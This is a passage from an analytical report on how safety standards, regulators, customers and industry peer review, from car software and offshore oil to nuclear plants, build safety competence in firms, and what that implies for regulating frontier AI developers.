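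That objection is sound about the crash. The car could not record whether Task X had stopped, so nobody could prove that it had. The evidence about Toyota's engineering is much stronger, because other people could repeat the counts and inspect the design. The software could also have been unsafe even if the driver made a mistake.

Courts have to decide such cases without knowing the exact cause. Seventeen days before the verdict, a federal judge in California ruled on another crash of a 2005 Camry. According to midpage's summary of *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), he let the design-defect claim proceed although the plaintiff could not identify a specific defect. He admitted evidence about coding practices but excluded testimony about a particular bug that the expert could have tested but had not. Under such a ruling, a firm's development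 process can become central to its defence, and a firm that has followed a recognised standard has far more evidence to show a jury.

ISO 26262 was published almost two years before the Oklahoma verdict, so the case did not start its spread. The verdict was also only one jury's, and the case settled before an appeal court could review it. Toyota agreed to pay a much larger penalty of $1.2 billion in 2014, but that penalty was for concealing problems with floor mats and sticking pedals and had nothing to do with software.

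### Whether certification makes firms safer

Wide adoption of a standard does not prove that it prevents harm. When the National Academies committee wrote its chapter, it could not assess how ISO 26262 would affect safety. Comparing cars from before and after its publication in 2011 would not show the standard's effect, because the cars' technology also changed.

Better evidence exists for ISO 9001, a general quality management standard against which auditors certify firms. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching firms that had adopted the standard with similar firms that had not and comparing their later outcomes. Adopters were far more likely to survive, and among surviving firms, they had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did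 not.

Matching makes this study more convincing than a simple comparison, but it cannot remove every difference between firms. A well-run firm may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to prosper. The study also measured injuries to employees, whereas functional safety mainly protects customers and bystanders, and ISO 9001 is not a safety standard. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that certifying a management system will greatly reduce injuries if the system does not specifically address them. The commercial benefits were much clearer, which helps to explain why firms pay for certificates.

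### What a standard cannot carry

A standard can require engineers to rate a hazard without ensuring that they rate it well. Ismail and Liu reported that different methods could produce different ASILs from the same data. Van Eikema Hommes suggested basing the ASIL on severity alone, because estimates of exposure can be subjective. That would remove one source of disagreement, but it would also require the same effort for equally severe hazards, whether they arise daily or once in a car's lifetime.

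Ratings also depend on assumptions about people. Helmig noted that ISO 26262 assumes a representative driver who is not tired, has average experience and obeys traffic rules. An auditor can check that the engineers wrote this assumption down, but cannot confirm from the documents that real drivers behave that way. Van Eikema Hommes therefore recommended that independent reviewers carry out their own hazard analysis instead of focusing on whether the safety case is correct. A reviewer who starts from the team's argument is likely to miss the same hazards as the team.

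A standard also covers only the dangers chosen when it was written. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed (ISO, 2011). That boundary made sense for brakes and airbags, but makes less sense for software that has to recognise pedestrians. Uber's software in Tempe worked as its designers had intended, so a perfect application of ISO 26262 could have left it unchanged.

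### Repairs for automated driving

ISO 21448, which addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), fills much of this gap. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, and hazards from foreseeable misuse. ISO published it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. They reduce the known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. At Uber, pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks belonged among the known situations, since the company's trainers warned operators about them.

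UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, was written for vehicles without a human driver. Koopman, who had testified against Toyota, was its main author. A developer must produce a safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation, including maintenance and the behaviour of passengers and other road users. The standard contains long lists of topics that the case must either address or dismiss with a reason. The developer must also choose indicators that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in use, and have an independent assessor examine the case.

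UL 4600 can accommodate unforeseen technology because it does not prescribe a particular design, test method or pass mark. This also makes its value depend even more on the skill and honesty of the people making and checking the safety argument. Its prompts can pass on lessons from past accidents, but a team that wants to finish quickly can answer each of them with a plausible sentence.

The two documents supplement ISO 26262 rather than replace it, because a sensor in an automated car can still break. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) discusses all three as ways to reduce risk during development. The full version of ISO 21448 came out more than ten years after the first edition of ISO 26262, and companies tested automated cars on public roads for much of that time. A firm working on new technology therefore cannot wait for a standard that covers that technology.

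### AI standards in 2026

AI developers have several standards to choose from, but most apply to ordinary management or to particular products.

| Document | What it asks for | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, with policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews | Any organisation that develops or uses AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | No requirements; guidance on AI in safety functions and on protecting people from equipment that AI controls | Makers of machines and other safety-related systems |
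| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for AI components, control of training data, a safety argument and monitoring in use | Carmakers and their suppliers |
| European drafts for the AI Act | Risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management | Providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the four that a frontier AI developer can readily apply to its whole business. It requires the developer to identify risks, decide how to treat them and check that it has done so. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can leave out listed controls if it justifies the omission. The standard does not set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop training a model or withhold it.

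ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 are closer to traditional safety engineering. They help an engineer decide, for instance, whether a conventional circuit should be able to override an AI component. But both assume a machine or vehicle with a known job, for which someone can specify what a dangerous output would be. A general-purpose language model may write a poem for one user and operate a company's computers for another, so its developer cannot list the situations it will face the way Becker and colleagues listed 201 for a braking system.

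The draft standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The most capable general-purpose models are subject to separate obligations, for which the EU has a code of practice. A developer could therefore follow every document in the table and still have no agreed engineering method for testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or would evade human control.

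Several AI companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC standards. Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for services including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant. OpenAI has certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701, which cover information security and privacy.

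An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system within a stated scope. The auditor examines a sample of records and interviews staff to check whether the company has the required procedures and follows them. This has some value because a company that assigns responsibilities and reviews its own decisions is easier to hold to account. But the auditor does not repeat the company's tests of its models or certify that any model is safe. A company could release a dangerous model and keep its certificate if it had followed its own procedure for assessing and accepting the risk.

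## Regulators and large customers

A regulator can forbid a firm to operate, and a firm's main customer can refuse to buy, so both can demand safety engineering from a firm that sees no other reason to learn it. By contrast, a company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit loses a certificate but can go on selling its models. How much a firm learns depends on what it has to show the regulator or customer.

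### Three kinds of safety rule

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) explains the two distinctions a US National Academies committee used to classify safety rules. A rule can specify means (what a firm must do) or ends (what it must achieve), and it can address one source of danger or the firm's risk as a whole.

A prescriptive rule specifies how to control one hazard, for instance by fitting a certain type of shutdown valve on every pipeline. The firm needs someone who can read the rule and check the valve. The regulator has already done the hazard analysis, so if a firm builds something the regulator did not foresee, perhaps nobody has analysed its hazards.

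A duty to run a safety management system also specifies means, but these cover all of the firm's risk. They include analysing threats and revising the safety plan at regular intervals, according to the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. The firm then needs people who can find hazards, write workable procedures and investigate incidents. But it is often unclear what counts as good management. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that regulators therefore have to intervene at several stages of a firm's work.

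A firm required to make a safety case must explain to an assessor why a particular installation is safe enough, and the assessor can reject the explanation.

| Rule | Competence the firm has to build | How a firm can comply without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Reading rules and checking equipment | Not applicable, since the rule asks for little more |
| Safety management system | Finding hazards, running procedures, correcting failures | Keep the documents in order |
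| Safety case | Hazard analysis, estimating risk, defending an argument under questioning | Pay a consultant to write it |

A 2018 study by the National Academies found that regulators usually combine rules requiring management systems with specific rules for known dangers. The study also warned regulators to consider whether they could enforce management-system rules before adopting them.

### Britain after Piper Alpha

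Offshore oil allows a rough comparison of the three, because Britain and the United States both began with prescriptive rules and each replaced them with something different after a disaster. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, says that Britain's early rules encouraged a compliance mentality and gave oil companies little incentive to assess the risks of each workplace. American inspectors relied on hardware checklists, and a National Academies report found that these fostered an attitude of "compliance equals safety".

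On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump after maintenance. Gas condensate leaked from it and exploded, and 167 people died. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. New regulations, which took effect in May 1993, required every installation to have a safety case showing that its management system was adequate and that its operator had reduced the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, operators could not legally run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

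HSE's assessors sent companies written notes on weaknesses, ranked by severity. By the end of March 1995, they had sent 13 notes on problems that companies had to resolve before acceptance and 575 on problems that might prevent it, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of the notes, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% management systems. Companies responded by installing new equipment, repeating hazard analyses more rigorously and better protecting escape routes from fire. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline, many only after the operator had promised major improvements.

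These changes to equipment are good evidence of working adoption. Aberdeen University researchers, hired by HSE to survey 21 companies, also found signs of growing competence. One manager told them the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". Fifteen of the 16 oil companies said the rules had also benefited their operations overseas, where British law did not apply. But companies often paid outside contractors to estimate the risks numerically, usually because they lacked the expertise. A company that buys in its risk estimates may get its safety case accepted without learning to judge those estimates.

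The regulations were also expensive. The researchers estimated that the industry had spent or committed about £1.2 to £1.4 billion on them by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about paperwork, and drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a large production platform suited them. More than a fifth of the 1,102 workers who answered a questionnaire wrongly thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

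### Did the safety cases reduce risk?

HSE's main evidence came from 13 installations whose safety cases had usable estimates of risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the other ten together cut expected deaths by about one every two years. These figures are the companies' own forecasts, and some counted improvements that were still unfinished. HSE also cautioned that the regulations were probably not the only cause. Only nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited Cullen's report.

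Acheampong and colleagues studied what happened afterwards, using records from 1995 to 2011 of oil and gas releases, the kind of leak that destroyed Piper Alpha. After allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that releases fell by about 3.2% a year, which compounds to roughly 40% over the period.

This decline may not be due to safety cases. The study has no comparison group of installations without them, and technology improved during those years. When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to their model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the regime, argued in *Times Higher Education* that deaths and serious injuries had not fallen significantly since Piper Alpha and that the industry was "massaging" its injury figures. He was counting mostly everyday accidents, whereas safety cases are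 meant to prevent rare disasters, so both he and HSE could be right. The evidence that safety cases changed equipment and risk assessments is much stronger than the evidence that they saved lives.

### The United States after Deepwater Horizon

In 2009 the US offshore regulator proposed to require four parts of a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), which the industry had until then adopted voluntarily: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity. It chose these four because accident reports often showed poor awareness of risk and poor discipline. The following April, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. That October the regulator made all 13 parts of the industry's standard compulsory. In 2013 its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement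 (BSEE), added four more, including every worker's authority to stop dangerous work, and required audits by accredited outside firms.

BSEE (2024) analysed 50 audit reports from late 2020 to late 2023. Operators had programmes for all 17 parts and mostly had the required documents. Twelve parts had improved since earlier audits. The other five produced most of the deficiencies and included all four that the regulator had singled out in 2009. BSEE described "stalled progress", and its measures of safety performance had levelled off or occasionally worsened.

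The companies often responded to the audits superficially. They corrected a document or restocked protective equipment but rarely asked why the problem had occurred or checked whether their other platforms had it too. Auditors had also visited few of the drilling rigs then operating, although the disaster had happened on one. BSEE concluded that its own requirements focused on documentation and did too little to combine the 17 parts into one approach to risk.

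In 2012, the National Academies' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* recommended that BSEE judge companies by attitudes and actions rather than paperwork. The committee also preferred audits by trained company employees from outside the facility, because a company would be more likely to act on findings it regarded as its own. BSEE chose outside auditors, presumably because the public would trust them more, according to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023). That review called SEMS potentially the most significant safety reform after the disaster but found companies' commitment uneven.

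Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon* reports that BSEE can require management systems only of operators, even though contractors do at least 80% of offshore work.

Nobody has run a fair test of the British rules against the American ones, and the two industries differ in many ways. But the records suggest why the British rules produced more engineering changes. A British assessor read the safety argument for a particular platform and could keep it from operating, while an American auditor checked a company's system every three years, often without seeing its rigs.

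### What inspections and publicity achieve

Better evidence on enforcement comes from ordinary workplaces, which are numerous enough for statistics. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied 409 California firms in dangerous industries that inspectors had chosen at random between 1996 and 2006. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn, so they matched each firm with a similar uninspected one. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26% relative to the matched firms. The study found no harm to the firms' sales, employment or survival. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence "moderate" because of the matching.

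The same three researchers later studied a lottery in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) selected workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, or by 4% among workplaces actually inspected, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries and cost about $3,400, or $4,250 per injury prevented.

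The federal trial is larger and better designed, and its effect is smaller. The two studies also counted injuries differently, so they may not contradict each other. Inspections seem to help somewhat, at low cost, with dangers an inspector can see on a visit. Neither study measured whether firms became better at finding hazards themselves.

An inspection can also affect firms that the inspector never visits. From 2009, OSHA sent local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a set amount, which was $40,000 in most regions. Because firms did not know about the cutoff, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) could compare compliance around workplaces just above it with compliance around those just below. One press release improved other workplaces' compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. According to Duke's Sanford School of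 Public Policy, violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within 5 km, and the effect weakened with distance.

Estimates of the effect's size depend on the method. Johnson's 2017 working paper gave what he called a conservative estimate of 40 inspections or more. It also found improvement only where trade unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. Publicity therefore works best when somebody can penalize a badly run firm for its record. It also depends on an inspector finding the violation first, and in 2016 federal and state inspectors visited less than 1% of workplaces.

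### Safety cases for hospital software

Software firms have had to write safety cases too. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two legally binding standards for digital products used in care. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which must identify how its product could harm patients, reduce those risks and set out the evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product, which must write its own safety case because software that is safe in one hospital can be dangerous in another. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, must carry out each assessment.

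A coding error in QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke, forced doctors to review seven years' worth of patients who had received wrong scores.

These standards cover both manufacturer and customer, require a named specialist, and forbid an NHS organisation to buy a product without the manufacturer's safety case or use it without its own. But no central body monitors compliance. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom of information law in early 2025 to ask 239 NHS organisations how many digital products they used and how many had safety cases. The 178 that gave at least partial data reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product once for each organisation using it.

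Among the deployments with data on compliance, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. Only 13 organisations had both for everything they used, and 16 had none. A hospital that cannot find a safety case cannot use it when the software changes or a patient comes to harm. However, a missing safety case does not prove that a product is unsafe, and some manufacturers may have written cases that the hospital never requested or later lost.

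A follow-up study that BMJ Group summarised in August 2026 found that organisations had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer each. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, averaged 1.3 officers and 107 deployments. On those averages, a full-time officer working 1,800 hours a year is responsible for about 82 deployments and has about 22 hours for each. This overstates the time available, because most officers did the work alongside other duties. Some organisations refused the original request, citing exemptions for crime prevention or for health and safety, which suggested to the researchers that these organisations did not understand what clinical safety meant.

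The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to enforce the standards. NHS England is considering changes to both standards in its *Review of digital clinical safety standards* and held a public consultation from June to September 2026. Britain's offshore rules also required safety cases, but HSE read every one before a platform could operate. In the NHS, no one read the safety cases, so manufacturers had little reason to write good ones, and most hospitals did not write them.

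### NASA as a customer

A customer with its own expertise can do much of a regulator's work. In 2014 NASA's Commercial Crew Program gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies designed and owned their spacecraft, but NASA had to certify the spacecraft before regular flights. NASA set a target of no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. The companies submitted hazard reports, which explained what could cause each hazard, how the design controlled it and what evidence showed that the controls worked. NASA engineers reviewed the reports and could send them back.

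SpaceX was 12 years old and had never flown a person, so it was learning from this process as well as being examined. In April 2019 its Crew Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test with nobody on board. SpaceX investigated with NASA's help and found that propellant had leaked into the pipes that pressurised the escape engines. When the system pressurised, the propellant hit a titanium valve and ignited it. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until the engines are needed. Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in May 2020.

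In November 2018, NASA announced safety reviews of workplace culture at SpaceX and Boeing, after SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, smoked marijuana during a recorded interview. NASA carried out a full review at SpaceX but only a limited one at Boeing, which had decades of experience in human spaceflight.

That confidence proved misplaced in December 2019, when Boeing's Starliner capsule flew without a crew and failed to reach the space station because its clock was 11 hours wrong. During the flight, engineers found a second software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after separating. Boeing had tested the software in sections but had not run the whole mission from start to finish. The reviews that followed produced 80 recommendations. NASA then ordered the full culture review of Boeing that it had skipped, with interviews of managers, engineers and technicians.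 Steve Stich, who managed the program, admitted in 2020 that NASA had naturally spent more time on SpaceX's newer approach and perhaps too little on Boeing's traditional one.

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and helium leaked from its propulsion system. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and its two astronauts, who had expected to stay about a week, returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. In February 2026 NASA published its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found failures in hardware, testing, leadership and culture, and held both NASA and Boeing responsible. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency's wish to have two working suppliers had influenced engineering decisions.

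NASA knew the technology, could demand any document and paid for the work, advantages that few customers have. It was still less thorough in checking the supplier it trusted, and it had its own reasons for wanting that supplier to succeed. SpaceX, which NASA questioned harder, learned more than that supplier did.

Frontier AI developers have no customer like this. They sell to many businesses and individuals, most of whom could not assess a hazard report. Governments that buy models for defence or public services could come closest, if they employed people able to question the developer's analysis and were willing to accept a delay.

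### What the law requires of AI developers

Frontier AI developers face four main sets of rules in Europe and the United States. The European code explains in detail what the EU's AI Act requires for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show in another way that it meets the Act's obligations.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
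|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025; the Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Safety framework, risk assessment before release, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
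| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration has opened | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028, among other duties |

The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required such audits.

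All four mainly require a developer to manage its own risks and tell others how. The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer has to write. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based the example mainly on the code and partly on SB 53.

The developer starts with four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. For each, it defines capability levels, including at least one beyond its current models, and the safeguards each level requires. In METR's example, a model reaches one cyber level when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, compares the result with the levels, adds a safety margin and decides whether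 the risk is acceptable. It repeats the full assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It also gives outside evaluators access to versions of the model with few safeguards.

These levels resemble the car industry's ASILs, but carmakers share a table for assigning ASILs, while each AI developer makes its own. The code does not prescribe METR's levels or safeguards, and METR warns that its safeguards might be insufficient. METR's text also has placeholders, such as one for the developer's justification of when it runs its tests. A developer with no competence in risk assessment could fill these in as easily as it could the prompts in UL 4600.

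The other important difference from the North Sea is that these rules leave the decision to release a model with the company, although they give outsiders something to read. The AI Office receives the developer's report on a model, but the developer doesn't need the office's approval to release it. The California and New York laws don't require a regulator to accept a developer's framework either.

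The penalties also vary a lot. The RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered firm's annual revenue. California's limit is also $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm just above New York's revenue threshold, that maximum is about 15 times as large.

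A law can still be useful if its fines are small. Johnson's study suggests that firms fear publicity, and a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him the same. A finding that an AI developer broke its own safety framework could drive away customers, staff and investors. But the inspectors in Johnson's data had found violations of detailed rules that applied to everyone. With an AI developer, there is nothing to publicise until someone can show that its framework was inadequate or that the developer didn't follow it.

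### Who can judge the reports

HSE's 588 notes to oil companies show what an effective reader of safety cases does. An assessor has to know what adequate fire detection would be to tell a company that its own is inadequate. BSEE still depends on outside auditors because, as the National Academies found in 2023, it has not yet built up its own group of accredited auditors. In the NHS, nobody at the centre had the job of reading safety cases.

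AI regulators have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies they oversee, and few public bodies can match the salaries that OpenAI and Anthropic advertise. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and people working on research and industrial policy. Olson estimated that OpenAI alone had about 200 full-time safety staff.

A regulator needs fewer experts than the companies do, since checking an argument takes less work than building one. It also has to read reports from only a handful of frontier developers, whereas HSE had to assess 225 installations in about two and a half years. But it needs some people who could have done the original analysis. They could carry out the separate hazard analysis that Van Eikema Hommes recommended to reviewers of car safety.

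Illinois will rely on independent auditors, who could supply expertise that the state lacks. BSEE's experience suggests that, before the first audits in 2028, the state should decide what auditors must examine. Otherwise they may skip the riskiest work, as offshore auditors mostly skipped drilling rigs. At an AI developer, the riskiest work could involve models that only its own staff use. The state should also plan to check whether companies have corrected the cause of each problem as well as the document in which it appeared.

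### The case against early rules

Some people argue that governments should wait to regulate AI because methods for judging its risks are still immature. A law written today might require tests that researchers abandon in two years. Companies would then have to keep running those tests, and would hire people to satisfy the law instead of people who could develop better methods.

The American offshore rules, for example, incorporate the third edition of the industry's standard, from 2004. The industry published a fourth edition in December 2019, partly to close gaps in how companies managed risk. Auditors were still checking companies against the third edition in late 2023, even though the regulator, BSEE, thought the new one would help. In an undated notice, *Latest SEMs News*, BSEE said it had not yet begun a formal evaluation of whether to adopt the fourth edition. If a regulator takes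 this long with a standard for oil platforms, a regulator of AI models could fall far behind on tests.

A law can require a firm to be competent without choosing its methods. Britain's regulations required oil companies to show that their risks were as low as reasonably practicable, but let them decide how. The EU code lets developers define their own levels of capability, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate standards and best practices, which can change without a new law. Waiting is also risky, given Cohen and Levinthal's warning about firms that start learning too late.

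This reply is persuasive for the duties to analyse hazards, report incidents and let outsiders check the work, which would be useful whatever tests researchers prefer. It is less persuasive on how much risk is acceptable. If the law lets developers decide that, a lenient developer can set a high limit and still comply in full. Only a regulator that understands the methods can object, so a flexible law requires more expertise from the regulator's staff than a prescriptive one does.

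## Industry bodies and peer review

Firms often have expertise that their regulator lacks, and some industries have used it to police themselves. After an accident in 1979, US nuclear operators founded a body to inspect their plants, and it gained real power over them. Chemical companies adopted a shared code of practice after a far deadlier accident in 1984, but in its early years firms that followed it cut their pollution no faster than firms that did not.

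### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. In December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) quotes officials who described each company before the accident as an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the operators understood that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

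The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked in about 2010. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from nuclear operators for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other operators for that inspection only. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took another week or two to write and review its report. It watched plant staff handle simulated emergencies, and it examined maintenance, engineering, training and safety culture.

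Inspectors averaged four or five inspections a year, so someone on loan would see six to ten plants before returning home. Plants could therefore learn from each other's tacit knowledge without hiring away each other's staff.

INPO describes its current work in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff, including those on loan, and a budget of about $110 million. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. It still visits each plant about every two years, but full reviews now alternate with visits by teams whose size depends on the plant's performance.

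Between visits, plants must report events to INPO, within six working days in urgent cases. INPO looks for patterns and circulates the lessons. Its two highest levels of report contain recommendations that every member must act on, so a near miss at one plant can change procedures at all the others. Inspectors later check whether each plant's response worked.

### Grades, insurance and training

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets the chief executives in private and tells them every plant's grade. Around 2010, about 40% of plants were graded 1, 40 to 50% were graded 2, and 10 to 15% were graded 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a plant graded 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1.

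INPO's grades distinguish between plants that all satisfy the regulator. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Annual Assessments for Nation's Nuclear Plants* (2026), 90 of 95 reactors reached the highest category for 2025. If the grades are still distributed as they were in 2010, many executives whose plants have the regulator's best rating must admit to their peers that other plants are better.

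The grades also affect insurance costs, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried.

An independent board accredits each nuclear plant's training programmes, renews the accreditation every six years and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recognises that the board's standards meet the federal rule on training. By contrast, no outside body checked whether engineers used what they had learned in Google's hazard analysis courses.

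INPO's power was clearest in its dispute with Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and increasingly detailed letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had not been enough, since replacing the managers took at least three years and a government order.

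INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes accused INPO of inspecting plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

### How much INPO contributed

US nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. The National Commission reported in 2011 that they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and that collective radiation accident rates were a sixth of those in the 1980s. At the end of 2024, the median capability factor, the share of its full output a plant is able to produce, was above 93%. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events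 from their 2021 level.

INPO's contribution to the improvement is difficult to measure because every US operator has belonged to it continuously, so there are no non-members to compare. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO, the operators' own culture, and the NRC and its focus on the largest risks. The institute is the industry's lobby group, so it has reason to praise everyone involved.

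Ownership is another possible explanation. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014) found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that safety improved under the new owners, although some policymakers had feared they would neglect it to save money.

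She used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. In a hypothetical case where yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, she would attribute two of the four fewer incidents to the sale and the other two to whatever was improving all reactors.

Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, explained that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents because a plant that has to shut down has no electricity to sell. A 2012 study by Davis and Wolfram, summarised in Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019), supports this account of the incentives. It found that the sold reactors also made much better use of their capacity.

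Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised several issues with this finding when they replicated the study, and Hausman (2019) replied to them in *Comment*. Even if the finding is correct, it does not show that INPO was ineffective. INPO inspected both groups of reactors, so any benefit to both would cancel out in the comparison. The sales also came too late to explain improvements before the late 1990s. Most likely, INPO showed operators how to run plants better, and competition later gave some of them a stronger reason to do it.

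### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989 as a condition of membership. American companies needed to repair their reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

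The association's members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required programmes but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to follow the codes.

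King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. Members were about a tenth of the firms but owned roughly a third of the plants.

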